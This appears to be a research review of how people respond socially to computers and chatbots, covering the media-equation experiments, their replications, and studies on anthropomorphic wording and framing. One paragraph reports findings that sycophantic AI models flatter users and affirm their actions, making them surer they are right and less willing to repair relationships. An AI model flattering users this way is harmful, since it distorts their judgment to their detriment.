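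One advantage of the test over a fixed examination is that the judge can follow up. Turing compared his game to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He thought a machine whose answers were "satisfactory and sustained" under such questioning could not be "an easy contrivance". ELIZA's results support this to some extent, since most judges identified it as a machine even in five minutes of small talk. A judge who asked for a proof, challenged one of its steps and then changed an assumption would learn much more about how well a partner understands than one who made small talk.

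Few judges in these studies questioned their partners in that way, so their verdicts provide little of the information Turing hoped for. Under the rules, a machine can also fail by performing too well. If a chatbot defended a difficult proof against every challenge, the judge would probably conclude that it wasn't human.

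## The media equation experiments and their replications

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, who taught communication at Stanford University, studied how people respond to computers. Unlike judges in an imitation test, who are trying to find out what they are talking to, their participants knew they were using ordinary computers and had no reason to think that a person was typing. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) argued that people nevertheless follow the same social rules with computers and other media as they do with each other. Researchers call this thesis the media equation, or "computers are social actors" (CASA).

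To design new experiments, Nass took any finding of the form "People will do X when interacting with other people" and changed the last two words to "a computer", as quoted in The Noisy Channel's *slouching toward creepiness* (2010). He then reran the original experiment with a computer in one person's place.

### Politeness, flattery and voices

If Reeves or Nass rang a reader to ask how she liked their book, she would probably say it was fine. She might be less kind if a stranger asked. To see whether computers benefit from the same courtesy, Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) ran two experiments for *Are people polite to computers?*

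In the first experiment, a computer taught each of 30 students 20 facts about American culture. The students then took a 12-question test, and the computer told all of them that the same eight answers were right. It also praised its own teaching, to make clear which opinion would be polite. Ten students then rated its performance on that same machine, ten on an identical machine in another room, and ten on paper. Those who used the same machine gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 10, and those who used the other machine gave 4.5. Ratings on the same machine also varied less, which the researchers took as a sign of white lies. A second experiment, with 30 people and computers that spoke, had the same result.

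The researchers tried hard not to suggest a personality. The text-based machine had no face, called itself "this computer" and never used "I". The students used computers every day and were not naive about them. According to Totally Human's *treating things like people*, everyone who had answered on the same computer later denied trying to spare its feelings.

In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work on a task with a computer that gave them sincere praise, flattery or neutral feedback. The flattered group knew that the compliments had nothing to do with their work. They still felt better, thought they had performed better and liked the computer more than the neutral group did, and they responded much like the group that received sincere praise. But a compliment can cheer people up even if they don't believe that anyone meant it.

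In a third experiment, which Nass, Moon and Green published in 1997, people heard a computer teach in either a male or a female voice. They thought the female-voiced computer was better at teaching love and relationships, and the male-voiced one was better at teaching technical subjects. Nass and Yen (2010), in *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop*, recall that participants called it ludicrous to assign a gender to a computer, and that all of them denied holding gender stereotypes. This result is weak evidence about whether people saw a mind in the machine, since a listener could apply the same stereotypes to the narrator of a recording.

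### Teammates and favours

Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, asked 56 students to rank 12 items, such as a flashlight and a compass, by their importance for surviving in a desert. Each student then discussed every item with a computer and ranked them again. The computer's ranking was a fixed rearrangement of the student's first one, in which the student's second item always came fifth, so every student faced the same amount of disagreement.

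The researchers then varied two things that hold human groups together. They told half the students they were on the "blue team" with the "blue computer", and the rest that they were working as individuals. They also told half of each group that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer. Sharing an evaluation made students see the computer more as a partner, think better of its information and move their final rankings towards its suggestions. The difference on this last measure was large, at about 0.9 standard deviations. The team name had no detectable effect on any of the seven measures.

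This result is mixed for the recipe, because a team name can be enough among people. In an experiment the paper cites, wearing a team's badge and sitting in a room with its name on the door made people more open to messages from supposed teammates. Nass and colleagues suggested that a name might also fail among people if they had just been told that their results were independent. The students who shared an evaluation also had a practical reason to settle their disagreements with the computer, whether or not they felt like teammates.

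Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, measured how much work people did for a computer rather than their opinions of it. A computer appeared to search the web for each of 76 people, and gave them either useful or mediocre information. They could then help a computer build a colour palette by comparing colours on the screen for as long as they liked. After useful help, people made an average of 11.0 comparisons for the same computer and 5.9 for another, identical one. After mediocre help, those who stayed with the same computer made more mistakes than those who moved to another, which Fogg and Nass called retaliation.

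The nuisance of changing machines couldn't fully explain Fogg and Nass's result, because the quality of the earlier help also mattered. But people may work harder on a machine that has just proved useful because they expect the effort to be worthwhile, without feeling that they owe the machine anything. Nass later described a comparison with Japan, where people also returned the favour to a second computer if it was the same brand as the first, so their response wasn't tied only to the individual machine.

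### The mindlessness account

Nass and Moon offered an explanation in *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000). They took the term "mindlessness" from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who used it for relying on old habits and categories without noticing what is different about the present situation. A social script is a habit of this kind, such as agreeing with a host who says that dinner turned out well. Computers produce words, respond to what the user does, and fill roles such as teacher, which are a few of the cues that usually come from a person. On this account, the cues set off the script, and the user follows it without attending to the evidence that nobody is there. She can do this without ever thinking that the computer has feelings, so she can sincerely deny thinking it.

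One of the media equation experiments involved no conversation. People who watched news on a television labelled as a specialist news set rated the segments more highly than people who watched the same segments on a "news and entertainment" set. The viewers had applied a rule about specialists without asking whether it made sense for a television, though presumably none of them believed that the television was an expert.

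Nass and his colleagues distinguished these social responses from anthropomorphism, by which they meant something more deliberate. Many drivers never shout at their cars, and those who do shout briefly and know they are doing it. The students in the teammate experiment responded socially for about 50 minutes and apparently didn't notice. *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century* (Lombard and Xu, 2021) counts both kinds of response as anthropomorphism, classing the drivers' as mindful and the students' as mindless.

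If social responses are mindless, distraction should affect them differently from considered judgements. In 2010 the communication researcher E.-J. Lee found that people liked a computer more when it flattered them, but also became suspicious of its claims and more inclined to dismiss its answers. The suspicion disappeared when they had to do a second task at the same time. People seem to have needed spare attention to discount the flattery but not to enjoy it.

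The participants' denials are weaker support. A person may deny having been polite to a computer because they followed a social script without noticing, or because it would be embarrassing to admit. The theory is also hard to refute, because a defender can say that the cues were sufficient whenever people respond socially and too weak whenever they don't. Lombard and Xu complain that CASA lacks explicit, testable propositions, and they try to supply some. For instance, they propose that a face or a human-sounding voice is enough by itself to produce a social response, but that language is not, because its effect depends on the wording.

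### Were people responding to the programmer?

A user who is polite to a computer might really be thinking of its programmer. The politeness experiment partly answers this objection, because the two computers were identical and presumably had the same programmer. If the students had been sparing the programmer's feelings, they should have been equally polite on both machines.

Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, directly tested whether people using a computer think of its programmer. All participants had the same interaction, but some were told they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. The two groups responded differently, which would not be expected if users think of the programmer anyway. The groups also responded differently in a second experiment, which replaced the programmer with an imagined person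 elsewhere on the network.

People evidently distinguish "the computer" from "the programmer". But mentioning programmers also draws attention to them, which could change a user's responses even if she was already vaguely aware of them. Whom users respond to may also depend on the technology. In 2011 Hong and Sundar found that people using cloud services judged the company providing the service rather than the machine in front of them. Most chatbots are cloud services, so some users who are polite to a chatbot may have the company in mind.

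### How equal is the equation?

Most of these experiments compared one computer with another, so they could show that people respond to computers in the same direction as they do to people, but not that they respond as strongly. To compare the strength of the responses, Shechtman and Horowitz, in *Media Inequality in Conversation* (2003), had 130 students discuss the desert survival problem by text with a partner whose replies all came from the same script. Some students believed the partner was a computer program, and others believed it was a student in the next room.

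Students who believed their partner was human wrote more, averaging 35 words per comment compared with 28 for those who believed it was a program. They also made over four times as many remarks that had to do with the relationship, such as compliments, advice, personal disclosures and sarcasm (an average of 11.9 compared with 2.8). Two readers who didn't know what each student had believed guessed it correctly from the transcript 79% of the time. When the partner's scripted lines were bossy, assertive students made nearly three hostile remarks on average to a supposed human, but stayed calm with a supposed program. Yet the two groups rated their partners as equally expert.

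Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) similarly found that people did more to engage or appease an interviewer they took for human, and concluded that the computer did not merit equivalent social status. The media equation therefore overstates how similarly people treat computers and humans. An average of 2.8 remarks is still more than none, but some of those may just be part of using language, since it is hard to discuss anything for long without writing something like "What do you think?"

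### Replications and the effect of familiarity

Other researchers have extended the findings to new groups and devices. Bracken and Lombard, in *Social Presence and Children* (2004), reported that 42 children aged eight to ten responded socially to a computer's praise. But nobody directly repeated the politeness experiment until Heyselaar did so with 132 people in the Netherlands, in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023). She used the original script, facts and questions, leaving out only the paper questionnaire. This time, people gave the computer an average of 5.7 whether they answered on that computer or on another one.

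The original effect was enormous. Heyselaar gives its *t* value as 3.5, and with ten people in each group this corresponds to a difference of

3.5 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 1.6 standard deviations.

With groups that small, a difference must exceed about 0.9 standard deviations to be statistically significant. An experiment of that size can detect a modest effect only when chance exaggerates it, so the published figure will be too high. Heyselaar's larger sample is consistent with a true difference of up to about 0.4 standard deviations, but not with one near 1.6.

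Her result could still mean that people were polite to both machines. She points out that people now tend to assume computers are connected, so participants may have thought the first computer would have access to what they typed on the second. The averages fit this explanation, since both of her groups gave about the same rating as the polite group in the original study. The match could also be a coincidence, because Dutch students in 2022 may have used the scale differently from Stanford students in the 1990s.

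Heyselaar instead favours the explanation that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new. In the early 1990s, even people who used computers daily mostly wrote documents and e-mails, and a computer that praised them was a novelty. She notes that social effects appeared with a talking navigation system in 2005, with a lost robot that asked for help in 2016, and in a study of whether people return favours to Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. They did not appear with a text chatbot in 2003 or with robots in 2021.

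This way of sorting the studies is not very convincing. People were unlikely to be tired of chatbots in 2003, and robots were still unfamiliar to most people in 2021. Heyselaar also lists a 2018 study of politeness to smartphones among the successes, although smartphones were everywhere by then. Better support comes from a study in which people talked with the chatbot Mitsuku over three weeks and found it less likeable and less believable each time, though they may just have discovered its limitations.

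A later preprint, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, reports that adults aged 18 to 29 no longer show the effect, while older adults do, particularly those aged 43 to 51. It attributes this to familiarity, but people in their forties have often used computers for longer than people in their twenties have been alive. If familiarity is the cause, it must depend on how familiar computers were when people formed their habits, not on how many years they have used them. Older people may also just give politer ratings when a person or a machine asks them directly.

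Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020), in *Building a stronger CASA*, suggest that people still behave socially toward machines but learn separate scripts for them. Someone who says "timer, ten minutes" to a voice assistant has learned to talk to it that way, though it would be rude to speak to a colleague like that. This would explain why a test based on human manners can fail even though people still have settled social habits with the device.

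Heyselaar used a machine with very few social cues, so her result is weak evidence about language models, which can hold a conversation. Göbel and colleagues' finding that frequent users see chatbots as more humanlike even suggests the opposite. In recent work closely related to the flattery experiment, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that when people asked for personal advice, AI models affirmed their actions 49% more often than other people did. Participants who discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic model, one that tends to agree with or flatter its user, became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also wanted to keep using the model.

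Flattery from machines can still influence people, but this doesn't show that the mindlessness account is correct. Fogg and Nass's participants knew that the compliments weren't based on their work. But Cheng's participants got replies about their own conflict from a system that could follow the story, so they could reasonably have taken its approval for an informed opinion.

### When is behaviour evidence of belief?

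All these experiments measured social behaviour, which is evidence that people believe in a mind only if they would be less likely to behave that way without the belief. Ordinary politeness is weak evidence by this standard. Nass traced the idea for the politeness experiment to his two-year-old son, who called a dog ugly and then asked whether that would hurt its feelings. Adults avoid making such remarks in front of dogs even though they don't think the dog would understand.

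Behaviour is more informative when it depends on what people believe the other party is thinking. When a teacher praises a student for solving a very easy problem, the student may conclude that the teacher has a low opinion of her, but only if she thinks the teacher has an opinion. Mishra (2006), in *Affective Feedback from Computers and its Effect on Perceived Ability and Affect*, repeated a study of such paradoxical effects with computers in place of the human evaluators. He recalls in *The ELIZA Effect-ion* that people preferred praise in every case. They apparently enjoyed it without wondering what it implied about the computer's view of them.

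People can also describe a machine in ways that don't match their considered opinions of it. In one experiment, people read a transcript of a robot conducting a health interview and described the robot in very human terms, but were later reluctant to say that such a robot would have moods or feelings. Some philosophers would say that beliefs are whatever guides our actions, so these people held a belief that they later denied. But a belief normally affects more than one kind of action. Someone who believed that a computer could be hurt should also hesitate to insult it from another room if it might find out, and should feel free to criticise it if it never could.

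Researchers could test why people are polite to computers by telling some participants that the computer will erase their ratings before any program can process them. If people are following a social script, these participants should be as polite as the others, because the cues are the same. If they are protecting the computer's feelings, they should be more candid. Dawkins seems closer to the second case, since he kept quiet about one doubt for fear of hurting Claude's feelings.

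## Experiments that change how a chatbot talks

Nass and his colleagues avoided giving the computer in their politeness experiment a personality, but many developers now deliberately give their systems one. Freire and colleagues use the term *anthropomorphic design* for deliberately giving a system human-like cues, such as a name, a voice or emotional language. Anthropomorphism occurs when people respond to those cues by attributing human qualities to the system. Experimenters can separate the two by changing how a chatbot talks while telling every participant the same thing about what it is.

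### Pronouns and voices

Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, had 2,165 American adults ask 20 set questions of what looked like a language model. The scripted answers covered medication, health, careers, travel and cooking. Every answer began "Here's what I found" for half the participants and "Here's what the system found" for the other half. Half of each group also heard a synthetic voice read the answers. Participants then rated the system on five qualities, including awareness and competence, for a maximum score of 25.

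The pronoun made no detectable difference to this score, and the voice raised it by only about 0.7 points. With two groups of similar size, the reported *t* value of 3.85 corresponds to a difference of

2 × 3.85/√2165 ≈ 0.17 standard deviations.

If the scores roughly follow a normal curve, then about 55% of the time a random person who heard the voice would give a higher score than a random person who only read the text, compared with 50% if the voice had no effect.

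People who heard the voice also thought the information was more accurate, although the words were the same. Neither cue changed how trustworthy they found the system overall. But when the system used "I", its answers about medication seemed more accurate and less risky, while its answers about careers seemed less accurate and riskier. Cohn and colleagues speculate that "I" made the system sound like an expert on medication but like someone giving an opinion on careers.

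This is a narrow test of the pronoun, because "I" appeared once per answer in a stock phrase that people may have stopped reading. In ordinary use, a chatbot's "I" comes with apologies, opinions and offers of help.

*Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) used the same cues to compare 1,530 American adults from four generations. Those aged 18 to 26 found the system less human-like, less conscious and less competent than older people did. But the voice raised anthropomorphism across the generations, with no sign that the young responded to it less. Growing up with talking machines may make people more sceptical of them without weakening the effect of a voice.

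### What makes a passage seem conscious

Kang, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI*, took 99 passages from conversations with Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus. Three researchers scored each passage from 1 to 5 on eight features, such as knowledge, fluency and empathy. Then 123 South Koreans, who knew that an AI had written the passages, rated how conscious each one made it seem. Kang and colleagues fitted a separate equation for every participant:

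rating = b₀ + b₁ × (self-reflection) + b₂ × (own emotion) + … + b₈ × (knowledge).

Each coefficient *b* estimates how much that person's rating changes when one feature rises by a point and the others stay the same.

The equation reliably predicted the ratings of 82 people. Self-reflection significantly raised perceived consciousness for 39 of them, and the chatbot's expression of its own emotions did so for 35. Knowledge significantly lowered it for 39. Empathy (recognizing the other person's feelings) had no clear effect. A passage about the chatbot's own sadness therefore tended to seem more conscious than one about the reader's sadness.

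None of these features reliably mattered to more than about a third of the 123 participants. Kang and colleagues sorted people into seven groups by what influenced them, and fluency raised perceived consciousness in one group and lowered it in another. This is some evidence against a simple version of the theory that fluent language makes people see a mind, but it is weak because a model like Claude rarely writes clumsily and the theory is mainly about thought rather than consciousness.

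The researchers also scored the features instead of varying them, so passages in which Claude reflected on itself may have differed in other ways, such as by coming from conversations about AI. Comparing versions of the same passage with and without the self-reflection would settle this.

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, varied the chatbot's style in more than 2,000 interactions with 115 people. Warmth and cognitive empathy (grasping what someone else is thinking) predicted how human-like the chatbot seemed, how much people trusted it and how close they felt to it. Competence predicted trust and usefulness but not human-likeness. The effects were stronger for personal topics such as relationship advice than for factual ones.

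So people can find a chatbot more capable without finding it more human. The two studies' findings on empathy conflict, perhaps because Kang's participants judged consciousness while Kadambi's judged human-likeness. Kang's participants also read empathetic messages addressed to somebody else, which may have contributed to the difference.

Ischen, Wang and Smit (2026), in *The Right Kind of Human-Like*, tested social cues common in customer-service chatbots on 373 people. They distinguished human-likeness of appearance, capacity and personality, and divided capacity into the abilities to feel and desire, to communicate, to choose and to think. An overall score can hide differences between these abilities. A friendly greeting, for example, might make a chatbot seem better at communicating but no more able to feel. The researchers recommend combining direct questions about how human a chatbot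 seems with indirect ones about particular abilities.

### Cataloguing and measuring human-like wording

To vary how human a chatbot sounds, experimenters need to know which kinds of wording sound human. In *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*, DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected 395 chatbot outputs from 50 news articles, social media posts and research papers, and found 19 kinds of such expression. One kind suggests vulnerability, such as "Please don't hate me" from Microsoft's Bing Chat. Other outputs implied a human life, such as Meta AI's mention of an air conditioner "that I never ended up using".

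The collection consists of outputs that someone had already called human-like or harmful. It is a good list of expressions to test, but it doesn't show how common each one is or how much it affects people.

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, devised an automatic measure of human-like tone, called HumT. For any text *s*, they use the old language model GPT-2 to compare the probability of the text after "He said" or "She said" with its probability after "It said":

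HumT(s) = log [(P(He said s) + P(She said s)) / P(It said s)].

HumT measures whether a text sounds like an individual speaking. "Hello!" gets a positive score because, in GPT-2's training text, a person is much more likely than a thing to say it. A string of computer code gets a negative score. Four students who knew the project judged samples of text, and their judgements agreed with HumT better than chance. HumT does not measure whether readers will see a mind behind the text.

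### One reply in four versions

Suppose a user mentions being nervous about a job interview and asks a chatbot how to prepare. The table shows a plain reply, followed by three versions, each more human-like than the last.

| What the step adds | Reply |
|---|---|
| **Nothing (plain reply)** | Prepare answers to common questions and practise them aloud. |
| **First-person pronoun** | I suggest preparing answers to common questions and practising them aloud. |
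| **Empathy and validation** | It makes sense that you're nervous, because you care about this job. I suggest preparing answers to common questions and practising them aloud. |
| **Own emotion and self-reflection** | It makes sense that you're nervous, because you care about this job. I'm nervous for you too, and when I look at that feeling, I think it comes from wanting to get this right. I suggest preparing answers to common questions and practising them aloud. |

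Cohn's results suggest that the pronoun alone will have very little effect. Kadambi's suggest that empathy will make the chatbot seem warmer and more human-like, and Kang's suggest that the chatbot's own nervousness will do the most to make it seem conscious. These effects can't simply be added up, because the experiments used different scales and participants.

Every version gives the same advice, so the user has no reason to think that one knows more about interviews than another. But the empathetic sentence might be real evidence of comprehension. If the user had never said she cared about the job, the chatbot would have had to infer it from what she did write, and she could reasonably give it credit for that. The sentence about the chatbot's own nervousness is not comparable evidence that it feels anything, for the reason Marcus gave in his reply to Dawkins.

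### Human-like behaviour over several turns

Most of these experiments used single replies, but people usually have conversations. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) tested four chatbots in 960 five-turn conversations each, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro playing the user. It measured 14 human-like behaviours, using a simple count for first-person pronouns and three language models to check the replies for the rest, such as claiming a body or expressing empathy.

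All four chatbots had similar profiles of human-like behaviour. First-person pronouns and validation of the user each appeared in more than half of their replies. Human-like behaviour was most frequent in conversations about friendship and life coaching.

For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening turn. A single-question test would miss these later appearances. They don't show that chatbots become more human-like as a conversation goes on, because if a rare behaviour were equally likely at every turn of a five-turn conversation, about 80% of its first appearances would still come after the first turn.

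Ibrahim and colleagues also found that a chatbot's reply was more likely to be human-like if its previous reply had been. They suggest that one such reply can set a pattern. Another possibility is that some conversations invite human-like replies throughout, as a chat between friends does.

To see whether these behaviours affect people, they had 1,101 adults talk with Gemini 1.5 Pro for 10 to 20 minutes. The model's instructions made it show either many of the behaviours or few. On a five-point scale of human-likeness, the average rating was 4 with many and 3.25 with few. The reported effect size, a rank-biserial correlation of 0.411, means that a random person from the first group would give a higher rating than one from the second with probability

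(1 + 0.411)/2 ≈ 0.71,

counting a tie as half. That is much further from 50% than the 55% for Cohn's synthetic voice. But the instructions changed many behaviours together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

Participants' reports that a chatbot talks like a person don't show that they believed it had a mind. A chatbot that reminisces about its childhood does talk more like a person, and participants could report this without thinking that it had a childhood. Ibrahim and colleagues also used a less direct measure. They asked participants for a short written description of the chatbot and calculated whether human pronouns would fit the description better than "it". For the median participant, human pronouns were about four times as likely as "it" to fit when the chatbot had shown many human-like behaviours, and three times as likely when it had shown few. Ordinary words for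 conversation, such as "answered" and "listened", may account for part of this, since they nearly always describe people.

A chatbot can also seem more understanding because it resembles the user. *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* (Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which each participant chatted with two versions of GPT-4 or its successor, GPT-4.1. The analyses included 89, 97 and 100 people, all of whom knew they were talking to AI. More anxious people felt a stronger connection to a version that used anxious language, and extroverts to an extroverted one. In the last experiment, people felt closer to a version that mirrored their own personality than to one with the opposite traits. The scale used to measure connection included the statement "I felt that they understood me".

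The opposite of a kind and reliable person is unkind and unreliable, so the last result might only show that people like pleasant company. But that can't easily explain why anxious people preferred an anxious chatbot. If people feel understood because a chatbot resembles them, the feeling is a poor guide to how much the chatbot has understood. However, the researchers told people they were testing whether they would get along with the AI if it were a real person. Like Weizenbaum's instructions to ELIZA's users, this invited them to pretend.

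### What brief exposure does

Contact with a chatbot may change what people think of it even if nobody adjusts its style. In *Attributing Mind to Large Language Models*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2026) ran four experiments with models including ChatGPT, LLaMA and Claude. Participants rated the chatbots' agency and experience. Some read short examples of replies, while others chatted with a model.

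*When Chatbots Can Start to Seem Like They Have Minds* (QOSHE, 2026), a summary by one of the researchers, reports that people tended to attribute more mind to the chatbots after exposure. Even a short demonstration raised ratings of agency, and in some cases ratings of experience. The summary gives the direction of these changes but not their size.

Reading examples sometimes had more effect than a live conversation. The researchers think this is because many people who chatted asked factual questions, as they might with a search engine, while the chosen examples showed humour, creativity and unusual reasoning. This explanation fits Kang's finding that knowledge makes a passage seem less conscious.

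The readers and the participants saw different replies, so the stronger effect of reading may not count against Garfinkel's theory, which predicts the opposite. A fair test would give each participant's transcript to a reader and compare how the two rate the same replies.

People who had used chatbots more before the study attributed more mind to them, as did people who generally tend to anthropomorphise. Kang and colleagues similarly found that people's belief that Claude might be conscious correlated with how often they used chatbots (ρ = 0.31) and how much they reported knowing about language models (ρ = 0.34). Several theories predict that knowing how a machine works should weaken attribution, but the second correlation is in the opposite direction. People who already find chatbots impressive may go on to read about them.

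Loneliness may also have a narrower effect than researchers first supposed. Jacobs (2025), in the thesis *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, reports that loneliness predicted how much experience people attributed to language models, but not how much agency, and that the relationship depended on earlier exposure. This makes some sense, because a lonely person has more use for a companion that feels than for one that plans. The large study that found little or no effect of loneliness was about gadgets, which offer little companionship.

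Exposure also seems to change how people see themselves. In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (2024), participants rated their own agency and experience before and after reading a model's replies. Afterwards they rated themselves higher on both, but thought these capacities less uniquely human. People may give higher ratings the second time they answer the same questionnaire, which could also inflate the apparent effect of exposure on ratings of chatbots. That can't explain the drop in perceived uniqueness, which suggests the replies did change some opinions.

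These experiments don't show what happens over months. The 21-day Replika study lasted much longer, but it compared a chatbot with word games, not one style of chatbot with another. In the three-week study of Mitsuku, people found the chatbot less likeable as time went on, so a first demonstration may impress people more than repeated use does.

### Small changes and old models

Ratings of machine experience usually start near the bottom of the scale, which makes increases hard to interpret. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), people thought a robot dog had far less capacity for experience than an ant. Suppose a demonstration raises a chatbot's average experience rating from 1.2 to 1.5, where 1 means "none at all" and 5 means "a great deal". The average is now more than twice as far from the bottom of the scale, but most people may still be answering "none at all". Many people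 could have become slightly less sure that the chatbot experiences nothing, or a few could have become convinced that it does have experiences. Researchers would need the full distribution of answers to tell which.

Participants may also guess what researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. This is especially likely when people rate a chatbot, see it do something clever and then rate it again, because the purpose is fairly obvious. Cohn's and Ibrahim's participants each met only one version of the chatbot, so they had less chance to work out what the researchers had changed. In a before-and-after study, a control group could rate the chatbot twice and read something unrelated in between.

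Developers have since replaced most of the models in these experiments. Ibrahim's profiles describe chatbots from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and may not fit current ones. People's responses to a given sentence should change more slowly, though they can change as people learn what chatbots usually write. Whether a rise in attribution is a mistake also depends on the model. Warm wording that makes people credit a chatbot with more comprehension probably misleads them if the model is weak, but it might correct an underestimate if the model follows the conversation well.

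### Less human-like wording as a remedy

If human-like wording encourages over-attribution, developers could remove it. Cohn and colleagues recommend considering alternatives to "I", but by their own results this alone would do little. DeVrio and colleagues describe a broader proposal, under which chatbots would not claim to have a body, relationships, opinions or emotions, or a human identity. Ibrahim's experiment is the best evidence that a broad change can work. People found the chatbot clearly less human-like when it showed few such behaviours, though on average they still rated it slightly above the middle of the scale.

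Cheng and colleagues retrained a model instead of instructing it. They collected 500 pairs of answers in which people had preferred the one with the lower HumT score, and trained a small version of Meta's Llama 3 to favour answers like the preferred ones. The new model, which they called DumT, had a less human-like tone and did better than the original on test questions about reasoning and safety.

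Users did not clearly mind the change. Of 500 questions where the two models' tone differed noticeably, a majority of annotators preferred DumT's answer on 40% and the original's on 36%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some annotators liked DumT for getting to the point, and one disliked a chatbot implying that it was sorry, "since they do not feel things". Others preferred the original because it was friendly and engaging.

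In hundreds of thousands of older comparisons, Cheng and colleagues found that people tended to prefer the less human-like answer. The gaps were small, at most about 4% in any dataset, and in many pairs the two answers came from different models. A better model may answer the question at once, while a worse one begins "No problem, I can help you with that!" People who chose the direct answer might have chosen it for its content rather than its tone.

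DumT did worse than the original on questions that tested ordinary chat. This may be partly because the benchmark's correct answers often have a friendly opening. But people also preferred a more human-like tone in replies to greetings, and Cheng and colleagues cite evidence that people favour empathetic language when seeking emotional support. A rule that suits questions about computer code could therefore make a chatbot worse at comforting people.

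Plain, impersonal wording might also make people less likely to think a chatbot has feelings but more likely to think it is right. Cheng and colleagues measured how high-status a text sounds by comparing its probability after verbs such as "commanded" and "pleaded". Less human-like text sounded much higher in status (r = −0.80), and people with high status tend to be seen as more competent.

Hedging creates a similar problem. In Cheng and colleagues' examples, a flat statement that the capital of Malawi is Lilongwe counts as less human-like than "Maybe it's Lilongwe?" That answer is correct, but a model trained to avoid a human-like tone might also drop the "maybe" when its answer is wrong. Developers could try to remove "happy to help" but keep "this may be wrong", then test whether users notice the warning.

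## Experiments that change what people are told about a chatbot

Researchers can also keep a chatbot's replies the same and change only how they describe the chatbot. If two groups read the same reply and judge it differently, the difference must come from what they believe about its author. Some descriptions lead people to see more of a mind in a chatbot, while others, such as saying that an AI wrote the message, lead them to see less.

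### Machine, tool or companion

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, divided 470 American adults without special knowledge of AI into four groups. Three groups each watched a different video about language models, less than five minutes long, and the fourth watched no video. The videos shared a narrator, an introduction, a conclusion and a short account of how models learn from data. One explained the mechanism that produces the text, one explained which tasks the models are good for, and one presented them as possible companions with intentions of their own. These versions followed Dennett's physical, design and intentional stances, respectively.

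All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 capacities. A factor analysis sorted the capacities into three groups. The "emotional" group also included free will, intentions and self-awareness.

| Capacities | Companion video | All other participants |
|---|---|---|
| **Cognitive** | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| **Emotional** | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| **Physiological** | 1.14 | 1.12 |

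The companion video raised the first two averages by about half a point. The effect remained when the researchers excluded the five capacities the video mentioned, so viewers were not just repeating what they had heard. But people who know little about AI have some reason to believe an educational video, so their higher ratings may just reflect trust in the narrator.

People also trusted what the models write less after the companion video than after the tool video (4.31 compared with 4.77). So people can see more of a mind in a chatbot without relying on it more.

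Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new people and found the same effect on attribution. This time, participants also answered eight obscure factual questions with two options each, such as whether it is possible to scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. A fictional language model called Theta suggested an answer to each. Half of its answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves, for instance by stating that diving is possible and then that the authorities have banned it.

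People agreed with Theta 85% of the time when its answer was consistent and 62% when it was not. The videos made no overall difference, but people who had watched the machine video agreed with only 57% of the self-contradictory answers. Anyone who ignored Theta would agree with it about half the time by chance, so these viewers were close to disregarding such answers. They still agreed with 87% of its consistent answers, although half of those were wrong too. The video seems to have made people more alert to faults they could see, which does not help them detect a wrong answer that is consistent.

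Ratings of cognitive capacities fell from 5.58 in the first experiment to 5.22 in the second, even though language models had improved in the meantime. The two samples may have differed in other ways. Within the second experiment, people who had seen the companion or tool video gave lower cognitive ratings if they had already worked with Theta. Theta contradicted itself far more often than real chatbots do. Lower ratings were therefore a sensible response to Theta, but anyone who generalised from it would underrate real chatbots.

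### Caring, manipulative or neither

In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked 310 people to talk with a mental health chatbot for about half an hour and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. The researchers told some participants that the chatbot had no motives, some that it cared about their well-being, and some that it would try to manipulate them. About half talked with GPT-3, and the rest with a version of ELIZA.

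According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of people told that the chatbot was caring believed it, compared with 44% of those told that it was manipulative. The table gives average ratings on a scale of 1 to 7.

| | No motives | Manipulative | Caring |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3: trustworthy** | 4.59 | 3.81 | 5.13 |
| **GPT-3: empathetic** | 4.15 | 3.88 | 5.24 |
| **GPT-3: effective advice** | 3.65 | 3.58 | 4.52 |
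| **ELIZA: trustworthy** | 1.88 | 2.02 | 1.83 |
| **ELIZA: empathetic** | 1.49 | 1.62 | 1.96 |
| **ELIZA: effective advice** | 1.24 | 1.09 | 1.26 |

Participants who were told that the GPT-3 chatbot cared rated its empathy about 0.6 standard deviations higher than those who were told it had no motives. None of the differences in the table was reliable for ELIZA. The descriptions could not make up for ELIZA's replies, which participants strongly agreed often made no sense.

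ELIZA's scores also count against the idea that people attribute understanding to anything that talks. People who had been told the program was caring gave it an average of 1.96 for empathy, even after using it for half an hour. People in the 2020s can compare ELIZA with better chatbots, which Weizenbaum's users could not do.

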